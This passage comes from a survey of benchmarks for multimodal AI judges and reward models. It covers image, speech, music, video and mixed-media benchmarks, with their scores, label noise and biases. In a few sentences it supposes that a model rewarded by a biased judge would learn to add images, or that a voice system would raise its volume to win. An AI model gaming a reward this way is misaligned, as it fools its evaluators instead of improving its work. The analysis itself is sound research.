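| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 70.3% | 16.1 points |

Hu and colleagues highlight a range of 27.7 to 49.3 points, but the bias was much larger in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They give Gemini 3 Pro's gap as 17.9 points, slightly more than their detailed results imply. They also call the bias universal, although Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the weakest judges, scored about 43% on both kinds of pair.

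This bias doesn't show in the overall score because the two kinds of pair are almost equally common. A judge that always chose the response with images would get 48% of the mixed pairs right, about the same as guessing. A model trained with such a judge as its reward would learn to add images whether or not they help.

### The best-of-N test

To test whether the judges' scores predict their usefulness, Hu and colleagues ran best-of-N selection on four other benchmarks, one for each task. A strong model and a weaker one each produced eight responses per prompt. Seven judges then selected the best response through a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons.

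Judges that scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench 2 also selected better outputs, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and model. With GPT-5 as the judge, GPT-4o's accuracy on EMMA, a set of visual reasoning problems, rose from 32% to 45%. The image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, a set of prompts unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Jiang and colleagues. The link is plausible but imprecisely estimated, since with seven judges the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.1 to 0.97.

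### Newer scores

*MJ1* is a version of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B trained to first describe the images, then list the claims in each response and check them against its descriptions. Training raised its average from 58.5% to 77.0%. That is 0.7 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's average, which is within the margin of error, but its lead of almost six points on text-to-image exceeds that margin. Its score on interleaved generation rose by 16 points even though none of its training data came from that task.

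The same untrained Qwen model's accuracy on editing and reasoning fell close to chance when the images were replaced with a grey square or with images from other items. Wording alone is therefore a much weaker clue to the better response here than in VL-RewardBench, where several judges lost little accuracy without the image.

Kan and colleagues trained 9B judges that write weighted criteria for each prompt before scoring the images. These judges reached 72.0% on text-to-image and 75.4% on editing. Among general models, Qwen3.5-397B scored 72.7% and 73.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.8% and 71.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% and 68.5%, worse than GPT-5 in the original tests, though the prompts may have differed. The scores listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro are identical to the original ones for Gemini 3 Pro, so they are probably not a new measurement. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports 70.8% on text-to-image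 for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

Reward models that output only a number still score lower than models used as judges. Li and colleagues trained a scoring layer on real and altered captions. With a 32B Qwen3-VL model, it averaged 59.9%, compared with 64.6% for the same model as a judge.

The prompts may also be easier than those of real users. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports smaller gains from better rewards on 791 of the benchmark's text-to-image prompts than on prompts from a public arena. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's prompts are simpler and require less attention to detail.

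## Speech and audio

A judge of speech has to assess how something is said as well as what is said. Two recordings of "I didn't say he took it" have the same transcript but may differ in stress, emotion, naturalness or background noise. A judge that reads transcripts misses these differences, so the main speech benchmarks test audio-language models, which take in sound and answer in text. The best of these judges come close to people on some features when one recording is clearly better, but they rarely recognise a tie. Many of the benchmarks' labels are also doubtful because they rest on small differences between average listener ratings.

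### AudioJudge

Researchers used to build a separate model for each property of speech, such as pronunciation or sound quality. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one general audio model with a suitable prompt could replace them. The researchers call this set-up AudioJudge. They drew most of their recordings from existing speech datasets and used about 200 pairs for each of six tasks. The table shows how often GPT-4o Audio and two new human annotators matched the labels.

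| Task | Source of the label | GPT-4o, separate clips | GPT-4o, joined clips | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pronunciation or not | Two native speakers | 46.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Faster speech | Speech sounds per second | 46.9% | 54.2% | 77.8% |
| Same speaker or not | Speaker records | 61.5% | 64.0% | 83.0% |
| Better synthetic English | Listener ratings | 70.5% | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| Better noisy Mandarin | Listener ratings | 70.5% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
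| Better synthetic Thai | Listener ratings | 65.5% | 65.5% | 77.5% |

In the "joined" version, the model receives both clips as one recording with a pause or tone between them, instead of two files separated by text. Manakul and colleagues suggest that this makes comparison easier because the model does not have to switch between text and sound. Most of the gain came from pronunciation, and the three quality tasks barely changed. Adding four solved examples to the recording raised the average only from 65.4% to 66.9%.

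GPT-4o did much worse when it rated each clip separately from 1 to 5 than when it compared clips directly. On the three quality tasks, it picked the better clip only 47–53% of the time with separate ratings, compared with 66–71% with direct comparison. Ties earned half credit, so a judge that gave most clips the same rating would score near 50%. But the ratings were also inaccurate, with a typical error of about 1.8 points.

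AudioJudge did better at ranking whole systems. For SpeakBench, Manakul and colleagues gave 13 voice systems 82 spoken instructions, such as to tell a bedtime story in a whisper, and collected 508 human comparisons of the replies. Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash then voted on each pair, one judging the words, one the delivery and one the sound quality. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking, but with only 13 systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 0.97.

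A second ranking test used synthesised speech versions of written answers from Chatbot Arena and kept the votes people had cast on the text. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that people's preferences between spoken responses agreed with their preferences between the written versions at a rate near chance. Votes on text can therefore show whether a judge follows spoken content, which it was prompted to assess, but not which spoken answer people would prefer.

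### Turning listener ratings into pairs

Speech researchers have traditionally asked listeners to rate each clip, usually from 1 to 5, and averaged the ratings into a mean opinion score. These averages are hard to compare between datasets because listeners and instructions differ. *From Scores to Preferences* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by pairing only clips from the same dataset and labelling the one with the higher average as better. Its benchmark, MOS-RMBench, has 9,240 test pairs from six collections of natural, synthetic, distorted and sung recordings.

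The two averages in a pair have to differ, but they can be very close. Suppose ten listeners rate two clips, giving the first 39 points in total (an average of 3.9) and the second 40 (an average of 4.0). The second clip becomes the chosen one. If one listener had given the first clip one more point, the clips would have tied, and two extra points in total would have reversed the label.

If individual ratings of a clip have a standard deviation *s* and each clip has *n* independent ratings, the standard error of the gap is

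SE = *s*√(2/*n*).

With *s* = 1 and *n* = 10, this is 0.45 points, more than four times the gap. If nothing else is known about the clips, the chance that a very large panel would also prefer the second one is only about 59%. A judge that always agreed with the large panel would therefore be marked wrong on about 41% of such pairs. A gap of 0.1 would need about 770 listeners per clip to be statistically significant at the usual level. With ten listeners per clip, a gap of a full point would match the large panel's preference about 99% of the time.

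Real listening panels often have fewer than ten people. *MOSNet* (2019) used data with four ratings per clip. Average ratings from a random half of the listeners correlated at only about 0.81 with the averages from all of them, even though the full group included that half. The two sets of ratings agreed much better on which systems were best overall. In *ParsVoice* (2025), with about seven listeners per clip, the reliability of the averages was 0.82 for naturalness and 0.59 for how similar two voices sounded.

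On the MOS-RMBench pairs with the smallest gaps, even the best reward model was wrong at least 40% of the time, and errors fell sharply as the gap widened. Cao and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with fine differences in quality. That may be true, but unreliable labels would produce the same pattern.

For synthetic English speech, Manakul and colleagues used only pairs whose ratings differed by more than one point, yet their two annotators matched just 71% of the labels. This can happen because each label reflects a panel's average rating, and one person's opinion varies much more than that average. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a single listener would prefer the higher-rated clip about 76% of the time when the gap is one point. MOSANET+, a specialised model that predicts listener ratings, matched 85% of the labels. Human accuracy is therefore not an upper limit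 for a judge on such pairs, although Manakul and colleagues treat it as one.

On MOS-RMBench overall, the best reward model scored 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.3% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 60.2%. The reward model had an advantage because Cao and colleagues trained it on pairs from five of the six collections, but it also outscored Gemini on the sixth, by 77.7% to 65.6%. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 58.5% on singing to 82.0% on distorted speech and call recordings.

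Fan and Williamson (2026, *PrefSQA*) tried to remove uncertainty about labels by adding noise to clean speech at known levels, so that the clip with less noise is better by construction. On pairs of synthetic English clips labelled from ratings, three of the four models they tested scored within 1.3 points of one another when both clips had the same words, and within 1.6 points when the words differed. On the pairs with added noise, the same three models ranged from 85.9% to 96.3% with the same words and from 81.1% to 90.4% with different words. Fan and Williamson argue that noisy labels had hidden real differences between the models. The results suggest this but don't establish it, because detecting added noise is also a different task from judging synthetic voices.

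Fan and Williamson also report that the models made very similar mistakes on the rated pairs. However, their measure compares how far apart the ratings were in the pairs each model got wrong, so two models could look alike while failing on different pairs. After adjustment for the number of pairs at each gap size, half of the errors that their own model, PrefSQA, made on synthetic English were on pairs with ratings less than about a third of a point apart. They suggest letting models declare a tie when two clips are nearly indistinguishable.

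### ParaPairAudioBench and the problem of ties

An overall quality rating does not show whether a voice did what the user asked, such as whispering or stressing a particular word. *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests five vocal features separately, using 5,175 pairs of natural recordings. The judge reads an instruction and decides which clip fits it better or whether they tie, meaning that both fit or neither does. There are no ties for speaking rate.

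The table shows accuracy separately for pairs in which one clip is better and for ties. Six people judged 50 pairs per feature, and the models judged every pair in both orders.

| Feature | People: one better | People: tie | Gemini 2.5 Flash: one better | Gemini 2.5 Flash: tie | GPT-4o Audio: one better | GPT-4o Audio: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking style | 86.0% | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18.0% | 69.0% | 3.8% |
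| Emphasis | 95.3% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 19.3% | 74.5% | 15.3% |
| Age | 66.7% | 38.7% | 77.5% | 35.5% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
| Gender | 86.0% | 75.3% | 84.9% | 43.4% | 65.3% | 13.2% |
| Speaking rate | 91.0% | – | 88.9% | – | 77.6% | – |

Overall, Gemini scored 61.5% and people scored 79.2%. Nearly all of that gap comes from ties. On the four features that include ties, Gemini averaged 80.9% when one clip was better, close to the human 83.5%, but only 29.1% on ties, compared with 68.8% for people. Gemini's tendency not to call ties probably raised its score on the other pairs, so the 80.9% slightly overstates how well it can tell which clip is better. The main exception is emphasis, where Gemini was 13 points behind people even when one clip was better.

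SpeechJudge-7B, a model trained to judge naturalness, averaged 33.8%, slightly below the 36.7% expected from guessing. Skill at judging naturalness evidently does not carry over to judging other vocal features. Joining the clips into one recording, which had helped in AudioJudge, made no substantial difference here.

Jeon and colleagues also conclude that judges rely heavily on the words when they assess speaking style. Gemini got 83.8% of style pairs right when both clips had the same words but only 36.6% when the words differed, while people scored about 86% and 85% respectively. But ties probably explain most of Gemini's drop. SpeechJudge recognised only 1.7% of the style ties but got 65.6% of the same-words pairs right, which means that few of the same-words pairs can be ties.

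If none of them are, the published figures imply that Gemini scored about 74% on pairs where the words differ and one clip is better. Its drop would then be about 10 points instead of 47, and GPT-4o would have scored slightly higher with different words (72%) than with the same words (66%). The evidence that judges rely on the words is therefore much weaker than it looks.

### Acoustic shortcuts

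RM-Bench showed that length and formatting can sway a judge of text. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, looked for similar biases in speech by changing one property of a recording at a time. They call a cue an acoustic shortcut if it affects a judgement of quality despite being irrelevant, or if the judge gives it much more weight than listeners do. They tested six judges, five of which can compare pairs:

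- **Loudness:** they made 80 synthetic sentences 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter, without changing anything else.
- **Silence:** they added half a second or a full second to both ends of the same sentences.
- **Wording:** they compared 149 short sentences with longer versions that had the same meaning, spoken in the same voice.
- **Emotion:** they used 800 recordings in which ten speakers read the same 20 sentences in a neutral, happy, sad or angry voice, all adjusted to the same loudness.

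Fifteen listeners judged 60 of the pairs, none of which had added silence. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, so 50% means no preference.

| Altered clip | Judges' preference for it | Listeners' preference for it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Longer, richer wording | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |
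| One second of silence at each end | 7–51%, depending on the judge | Not tested |

The preference for richer wording is the clearest case of a judge giving a cue too much weight. All five judges showed it, although wording should not affect sound quality. Length alone does not explain it, since padding the shorter clip with silence to match the longer one did not help it win. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely changed its preference (from 70.1% to 69.5%).

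Livelier delivery had a less consistent effect. Three of the five judges significantly favoured happy voices over neutral ones. Listeners tended to prefer the neutral voices, but with only 15 pairs this is uncertain. Judges and listeners both marked down sad voices, listeners more strongly.

Added silence mainly affected one judge, UniSRM, which chose the padded clip only 7% of the time, although its scores for single clips hardly changed. Pairwise comparison exposed most of the shortcuts more clearly than single scores did. Direct comparison is more accurate in AudioJudge because it is more sensitive to differences, but that sensitivity can also make the verdict depend on an irrelevant one.

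Human listeners preferred the louder clips slightly more than the judges did, so the judges may have been matching human taste. Huo and colleagues argue that this shows only that people notice loudness. The speech itself had not improved, and a judge with this preference could reward a voice system for turning up its volume.

That answer is convincing if the judge is meant to measure speech quality. If it is meant to predict which clip people will prefer, loudness is a legitimate clue, and ignoring it would lower its accuracy. Setting all clips to the same loudness before judging, as Huo and colleagues recommend, avoids the problem in both cases.

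The judges' explanations rarely mentioned what had changed. Huo and colleagues searched UniSRM's explanations for words about loudness and found that none used "loud" or "volume" and fewer than 1% mentioned decibels, amplitude or level. None mentioned silence by name, and about 1% referred to padding or to the start or end of the clip. All of them used general terms such as "naturalness" or "prosody" (the rhythm and melody of speech). When a clip repeated its sentence, four judges mentioned the repetition in 6–28% of their explanations. Users therefore can't rely on the explanations to spot these biases, although a word search cannot show what the model detected internally.

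### Music, other sounds, accents and conversation

*SpeechCritic* (2026) notes that work on speech judges has focused mainly on naturalness and sound quality. Most benchmarks for judges of other kinds of audio are recent and separate from the speech benchmarks.

Music has the most developed benchmarks. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on music generated from instructions that can include lyrics and reference audio. *MuseCritic* (2026) uses 733 pairs of songs from a public comparison site. Labeling is particularly difficult because, as *TuneJury* (2026) notes, musical preference depends heavily on individual taste.

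For environmental sounds such as rain or traffic, existing tests mostly check whether a clip matches its description. *AQAScore* (2026) found that audio models asked directly for a judgement did little better than guessing on one such test. A method that asks the model questions about the sound and uses the probabilities of its answers reached 77.6% on another. *CoTTAGE* (2026) introduces a judge for generated audio that also explains its verdicts.

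Accents have received much less attention. Huo and colleagues found no preference between North American and British speakers, but they tested only English and a small set of voices. Labels for accented speech may also depend on the listener. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners gave higher ratings for voice and accent similarity to speakers who shared their accent, and did the same for naturalness when synthetic clips were included. That dataset contains ratings of speech and does not test judges.

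Live conversation is difficult to test with finished clips because quality also depends on when a system speaks, pauses or interrupts. *SDiaReward* (2026) provides a benchmark of whole spoken dialogues, but general judges still assess timing poorly. In one example from *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026), an assistant cut off the user, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro described the transition as natural and GPT-4o reported no interruption.

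Transcripts are also a poor substitute for audio when judging turn-taking. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) avoids language-model judges altogether, citing their only moderate agreement with people when they work from transcripts. Fixed timing rules also have limits, because a long pause may be right in one exchange and wrong in another. In *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) found that such rules correlated at only 0.46 with human judgements, compared with 0.81 for a score that accounts for the speaker's intent. Their benchmark tests dialogue systems, so it does not show whether a judge could make the same distinction.

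## Video and mixed media

A judge of video usually receives only a sample of still frames, sometimes as few as 12, so the answers it compares may depend on an event that none of the frames shows. Video benchmarks are recent, and the best judges get about two-thirds of the pairs right. Results from benchmarks that cover several media suggest that training a judge on one kind of text answer helps it judge other kinds, but can make it worse at judging generated pictures.

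### VideoRewardBench

*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges choose the better of two text answers to a question about a video. It has 1,563 answer pairs based on 1,482 videos of up to ten minutes. The pairs cover perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety, and the perception pairs are split by answer length.

| Dimension | Pairs | Chosen and rejected responses | Source of the label |
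|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, long answers | 283 | Better and worse descriptions from different models | Majority of three annotators |
| Perception, short answers | 413 | Right and wrong option, or "yes" and "no" | Answer key |
| Knowledge | 238 | Correct and incorrect worked answers from one model | Answer key, then three annotators |
| Reasoning | 278 | Correct and incorrect worked answers from one model | Answer key, then three annotators |
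| Safety | 351 | Safe and unsafe answers to a harmless-looking question about a video | Automatic safety score, then three annotators |

For short perception, knowledge and reasoning, Zhang and colleagues dropped every question that a strong model could answer without the video or that Qwen2-VL-7B could answer with it. The first filter makes it harder to succeed from the wording alone, but the two together can push scores below chance. A yes-or-no question remains only if both models got it wrong, so the rejected response is usually the answer they both gave. There are 100 such pairs among the short answers, where most open models scored below 50% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 55.9%.

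GPT-4o is the best judge according to the abstract, but Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in the detailed results. The last column of the table below is calculated from the detailed results.

| Judge | Overall | Safety | Everything except safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.6% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2% | 82.9% | 57.5% |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 63.0% | 88.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 57.3% | 56.9% |
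| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.3% | 44.7% | 55.8% |

The top three models have about the same overall score, but Gemini leads by more than six points when safety is excluded. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained as a judge, scores almost ten points higher overall than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, entirely because of its results on safety. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for choosing a judge to check descriptions of videos.

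Newer general models do somewhat better. *You Only Judge Once* reports 68.2% for GPT-5 and 67.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over the five rows of the first table. Its scores for four older general models are within about a point of those reported by Zhang and colleagues, but its scores for two specialised judges are very different, at 14.7% instead of 56.9% for LLaVA-Critic-7B and 61.2% instead of 38.4% for R1-Reward. Guessing would score 50%, so the very low figures probably include many replies that the scoring program could not parse.

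This discrepancy undermines one of the main conclusions of the VideoRewardBench paper, that judges trained by reinforcement learning don't necessarily transfer better from images to video. Zhang and colleagues based this partly on R1-Reward scoring much lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. In the later tests, R1-Reward scored about six points higher.

Zhang and colleagues also found that taking repeated verdicts helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.6 points from a majority vote over nine verdicts, with the order of the responses swapped in about half of them. On VL-RewardBench, extra votes had lowered some judges' scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low randomness setting used there, which leaves little variation for a vote to average out.

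### Longer answers and repeated votes: VURB

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) introduced VURB to correct two weaknesses of VideoRewardBench. VideoRewardBench's responses average only 104 words and mostly contain no reasoning, whereas current video models often reason at length before answering. VURB's responses average more than 1,100 words, and all include reasoning. VideoRewardBench also shows each pair only once, so position bias can affect the result. In VURB, each judge gives eight verdicts per pair, with the order of the responses shuffled at random.

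VURB has 2,100 response pairs about 440 videos, some as long as an hour. Five models answered questions with known answers, and Wei and colleagues paired a correct response with an incorrect one if their lengths differed by less than 25%. Three annotators then checked whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. Pairs were dropped if any annotator objected, which cut the set from 2,450 to 2,100.

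The new benchmark lacks two useful controls. Unlike in JudgeBench, the two responses may come from different models, so a judge can again use style as a clue to which is better. Its construction also includes no step to remove questions that a model can answer without the video.

The voting rule creates another difficulty. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the chosen response in more than half of the eight verdicts, so a 4–4 split counts as an error. For a judge that flips a coin each time, the chance of success is

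½(1 − C(8,4)/2⁸) = ½(1 − 70/256) ≈ 36%,

where C(8,4) is the number of ways to split eight verdicts evenly. Wei and colleagues compare scores with a baseline of 50%, which is right only for reward models that score each response separately.

| Judge | Two verdicts | Eight verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip (calculated) | 25% | 36% |
| Flex-Judge | 26.2% | 37.3% |
| R1-Reward | 34.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 52.4% |
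| GPT-5.2 | 52.8% | 62.9% |
| VideoDRM (scores responses separately) | 63.8% | 63.8% |

Flex-Judge, which was trained to judge using only text, scores close to chance. R1-Reward scores well above chance, although Wei and colleagues cite its score of less than 50% as evidence that judges trained on images transfer poorly to video. They attribute the higher scores from using eight verdicts instead of two to reduced position bias, but random guessing also gains 11 points from this change because the verdicts split evenly less often.

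Wei and colleagues trained VideoDRM on 35,000 video pairs and 210,000 image pairs. It leads GPT-5.2 by only 0.9 points. If GPT-5.2 split its verdicts evenly on 1.8% of pairs, giving it half credit for those pairs would close the gap. Collecting an odd number of verdicts per pair would prevent even splits.

### What a judge can see in a few frames

Suppose a cook in an eight-minute video adds salt between 2:10 and 2:14. One response mentions the salt and the other says the dish has none. A judge that receives 16 evenly spaced frames gets one every 30 seconds. The frames at 2:00 and 2:30 don't show the salt, so the judge cannot tell which response is right. Even 64 frames, one every 7.5 seconds, would miss the salt if consecutive frames fell at 2:07.5 and 2:15. With 240 frames, one every two seconds, the judge would see it.

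More generally, if an event of length *d* is equally likely to occur at any point in a video of length *T*, the chance that at least one of *n* evenly spaced frames shows it is about

min(1, *nd*/*T*).

In the salt example, the chance that the sampled frames include the event is 13% with 16 frames, 53% with 64 and 100% with 240. A judge that misses the event has to rely on the responses themselves, and judges of answers about images already tend to favour the more detailed answer.

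The frame limits differ greatly between the judges that Wei and colleagues tested. GPT-5.2 received at most 16 frames, which in an hour-long video are almost four minutes apart. The InternVL models received 12, Qwen3VL-Plus up to 120, and Seed1.6-VL-Thinking up to 240. The scores therefore reflect the frame limits as well as the judges' abilities.

More frames helped some judges on VideoRewardBench. LLaVA-Critic-72B's score rose from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64. Qwen2.5-VL models gained less, and the 72B version lost six points on safety as the number of frames rose from 2 to 64. A model has to find the relevant frame, and some apparently struggle with so much visual input.

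Results on VURB give mixed evidence that the number of frames limits a judge's accuracy. Seed1.6-VL-Thinking scored 69.0% on long videos, compared with 63.0% for GPT-5.2, although it was a point behind on general ones. But InternVL-3.5-38B, with only 12 frames, did better on long videos (56.7%) than on general ones (52.8%). Judges may therefore be able to decide many of the long-video pairs from the written reasoning, or from scenes long enough to appear in any sample of frames. In one VURB pair, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong response after missing an important event, which may have fallen between the frames it received or appeared in one of them.

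### Labels that depend on a written criterion

Judge Anything (2025), by Pu and colleagues, was an early attempt to cover any combination of input and output media. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has only 100 questions about videos and tested five judges on them.

Two later benchmarks share the name Omni-RewardBench. One, by Chan and colleagues (2026), tests judges of models that take text, audio and visual input together. The other, from *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has 3,725 items in nine tasks involving text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

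Jin and colleagues add a written criterion *c* to each item, so the label depends on *c* as well as the prompt *x* and the responses *y*₁ and *y*₂. In one item, the prompt is a request for a full description of a video about roses. Response A tells a simple story in which a woman fertilises the bushes, steps back and smiles. Response B moves between shots of roses, soil, damaged leaves and several gardening products, most of which it names. The criterion is a coherent chronological flow of events, and the label is A.

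Suppose the criterion instead asked which response names more of the products shown. A names only the fertiliser, while B also names an insecticidal soap and two other treatments, so the label would become B. A judge that always prefers the smoother story would be right under one criterion and wrong under the other.

Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the items. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. One pair of responses can be judged on several criteria, with an average of 7.6 for generated images. The 509 items for that task therefore probably come from far fewer pairs of images, and errors on the items are not independent.

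Jin and colleagues tested whether judges follow a criterion that conflicts with their own preference. They first asked for a verdict without any criterion, then compared accuracy with the criterion on items where the first verdict matched the label and items where it did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 18.5 points lower on the second group and GPT-4o-mini 26.3 points lower. Some of this drop must reflect the difficulty of the items rather than a failure to follow the criterion, because a judge that misreads an image will often give the wrong verdict both times, and such items all fall into the second group.

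### Accuracy by medium and transfer between media

Omni-RewardBench by Jin and colleagues lets researchers compare the same judge across media. One of its two versions excludes ties, so guessing scores 50%, and the other includes them as a third option, so guessing scores 33%. The audio results for GPT-4o come from GPT-4o-Audio-Preview.

| What the judge compares | GPT-4o, with ties | GPT-4o, no ties | Gemini 2.0 Flash, no ties | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no ties |
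|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | 78.2% | 86.9% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Text answers about images | 61.7% | 75.6% | 67.9% | 76.3% |
| Text answers about videos | 69.3% | 77.1% | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Text answers about audio | 62.8% | 71.0% | 68.0% | – |
| Generated images | 59.3% | 69.6% | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| Generated videos | 65.0% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| Generated audio | 44.5% | 53.3% | 60.9% | – |
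| Generated 3D objects | 70.9% | 77.7% | 79.2% | 77.7% |
| Edited images | 69.9% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 72.5% |

All three judges did best on plain text, and GPT-4o scored close to chance on generated audio. Jin and colleagues count 3D objects among the weak areas, which is true of the average over all models, but 3D was the second-best task for GPT-4o and Gemini. The judges receive each object as a set of rendered views, so they are in effect comparing images.

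These differences do not isolate the effect of the medium, because the prompts and the models that produced the responses also vary from task to task. For example, one generator made all the audio clips, which may make the two clips in a pair harder to tell apart.

Jin and colleagues also found that models good at judging text answers to one kind of prompt (text, image or video) tend to be good at judging answers to the others, with correlations of 0.8 to 0.9. This could mean only that some models are better at everything. Their training experiment is better evidence of transfer. They trained copies of MiniCPM-o-2.6 as reward models on different kinds of preference data, none of which included audio. The table gives accuracy without ties.

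| What the model compares | Trained on text answers to text | Trained on text answers about images | Trained on generated images and videos | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text prompts | 85.3% | 85.8% | 59.8% | 85.8% |
| Text answers about videos | 76.8% | 77.9% | 59.7% | 79.5% |
| Text answers about audio | 74.6% | 74.3% | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Generated images | 51.5% | 47.6% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
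| Generated videos | 49.8% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 72.8% |
| Generated 3D objects | 56.1% | 58.0% | 77.3% | 77.7% |

The kind of response mattered most. A model trained on text answers about images did well on text answers about video or audio, but was close to guessing on generated images. Training on generated images and videos helped with 3D objects but did little for text. The model trained on everything was about as good as the best specialist in each row, so the skills did not seem to interfere with one another.

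Results from Wei and colleagues also suggest that training on image pairs can help a model judge text responses about video. A version of VideoDRM trained only on video pairs scored 51.7% on VURB's long videos. Adding the image pairs raised this to 62.2%, although it slightly lowered the score on general videos.

### Full rankings: MR²Bench

*You Only Judge Once* introduced MR²Bench in April 2026, which uses rankings instead of pairs. For the image part, people ranked eight responses to each of 240 prompts. Most of the responses came from models of very different strength. Each ranking contains 28 pairwise preferences, and researchers can also use it to see where in the order a judge makes mistakes.

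The main MR²Bench score measures how often a judge picks the best of four responses taken from a human ranking, and guessing would score 25%. This directly tests best-of-N selection, where judges with the same accuracy on pairs can perform differently. Suppose people rank four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, while one judge ranks them B, A, C, D and another ranks them A, B, D, C. Both judges order five of the six pairs correctly, so a benchmark of pairs would give them the same score, but only the second would return the best response.

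| Judge | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 49.9% |
| Molmo2-4B, trained as a reward model | 62.5% | 50.7% |

GPT-5 leads by 14 points on images, but it also wrote one of the eight responses to every prompt and may have favoured its own. On the 495 video questions, the five judges score within two points of one another, which is less than the margin of error of about 4.4 points.

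The video labels are much less certain, so the low video scores need not mean that judges fail at video. The researchers collected about 94,000 pairwise judgements on answers from 19 models instead of ranking the answers directly. Nineteen responses form 171 pairs, so with 497 original questions this is only slightly more than one judgement per possible pair. Many judgements contradicted one another, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers removed preferences until no such cycles remained, which cut the number from 57,998 to 45,036, and derived a ranking from the rest. If the remaining preferences do not connect two responses, their order in the ranking is arbitrary.

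The Molmo2 reward model reads all four responses in one pass instead of scoring each separately. This saves the most work when the prompt contains a video, because the model processes the frames only once, and it made scoring up to 3.9 times faster. Joint scoring also seems to be more accurate. In a controlled comparison with the same starting model, it found the best video answer 47.1% of the time, compared with 37.6% for separate scoring.

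## How the choice of pairs changes the score

Two judges that are equally accurate on ordinary pairs can score 40 points apart on a benchmark that keeps only hard pairs. The table compares how the main benchmarks choose their pairs.

| Benchmark | Items | Prompts | Responses | Selection of hard cases | Labels | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | Existing instruction and preference data | Several models and people | Misleading pairs that ChatGPT judges mostly got wrong | The researchers | No pairs without an objective winner |
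| IF-RewardBench | 842 prompts, 9,145 preferences | Single requests, conversations, system prompts | One model per prompt | About five constraints per prompt | People or programs, for each constraint | Only clear dominance counts |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Exam, puzzle, maths and coding benchmarks | GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o gets right only sometimes | Answer keys and programs | None |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, 11,943 comparisons | Factual, coding, maths and safety prompts | GPT-4o, except for harmful answers | Small errors, and style that favours the wrong answer | Answer keys, programs, human checks | None |
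| RewardBench | 2,985 | Existing datasets | Several models | All of LLMBar, within the hard chat section | Mixed | None |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | Mostly unreleased user questions | Several models | Three wrong answers per item | Models, programs, manual checks | 102 items with several right answers |
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | Existing preference data, exam and maths questions | Several models | 932 pairs that four small models all got wrong | Existing labels and answer keys, then people | No pairs that differ only in style |
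| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | Mostly existing datasets | Several models, or fixed short answers | No judge filter | Experts (46%), existing labels, rules | None |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 4,000 | Existing test sets and new tasks | 23 models and agents | No pairs on which nine judges nearly all agree (3,000 pairs) | Three annotators | Excluded, along with disputed pairs |
| MOS-RMBench | 9,240 | Six collections of rated recordings | Several systems and people | No judge filter | Average listener ratings | No equal averages |
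| Omni-RewardBench (Jin and colleagues) | 3,725 | Nine tasks in five media | Several models | No judge filter | Three doctoral students, using written criteria | A third option in one version |
| VideoRewardBench | 1,563 | Questions about 1,482 videos | One model or several, depending on the task | For most tasks, no questions that two test models found easy | Answer keys, annotators, a safety score | None |
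| VURB | 2,100 | Questions about 440 videos | Five models | Responses of similar length | Answer keys, then three annotators | None |

### Why designers look for hard pairs

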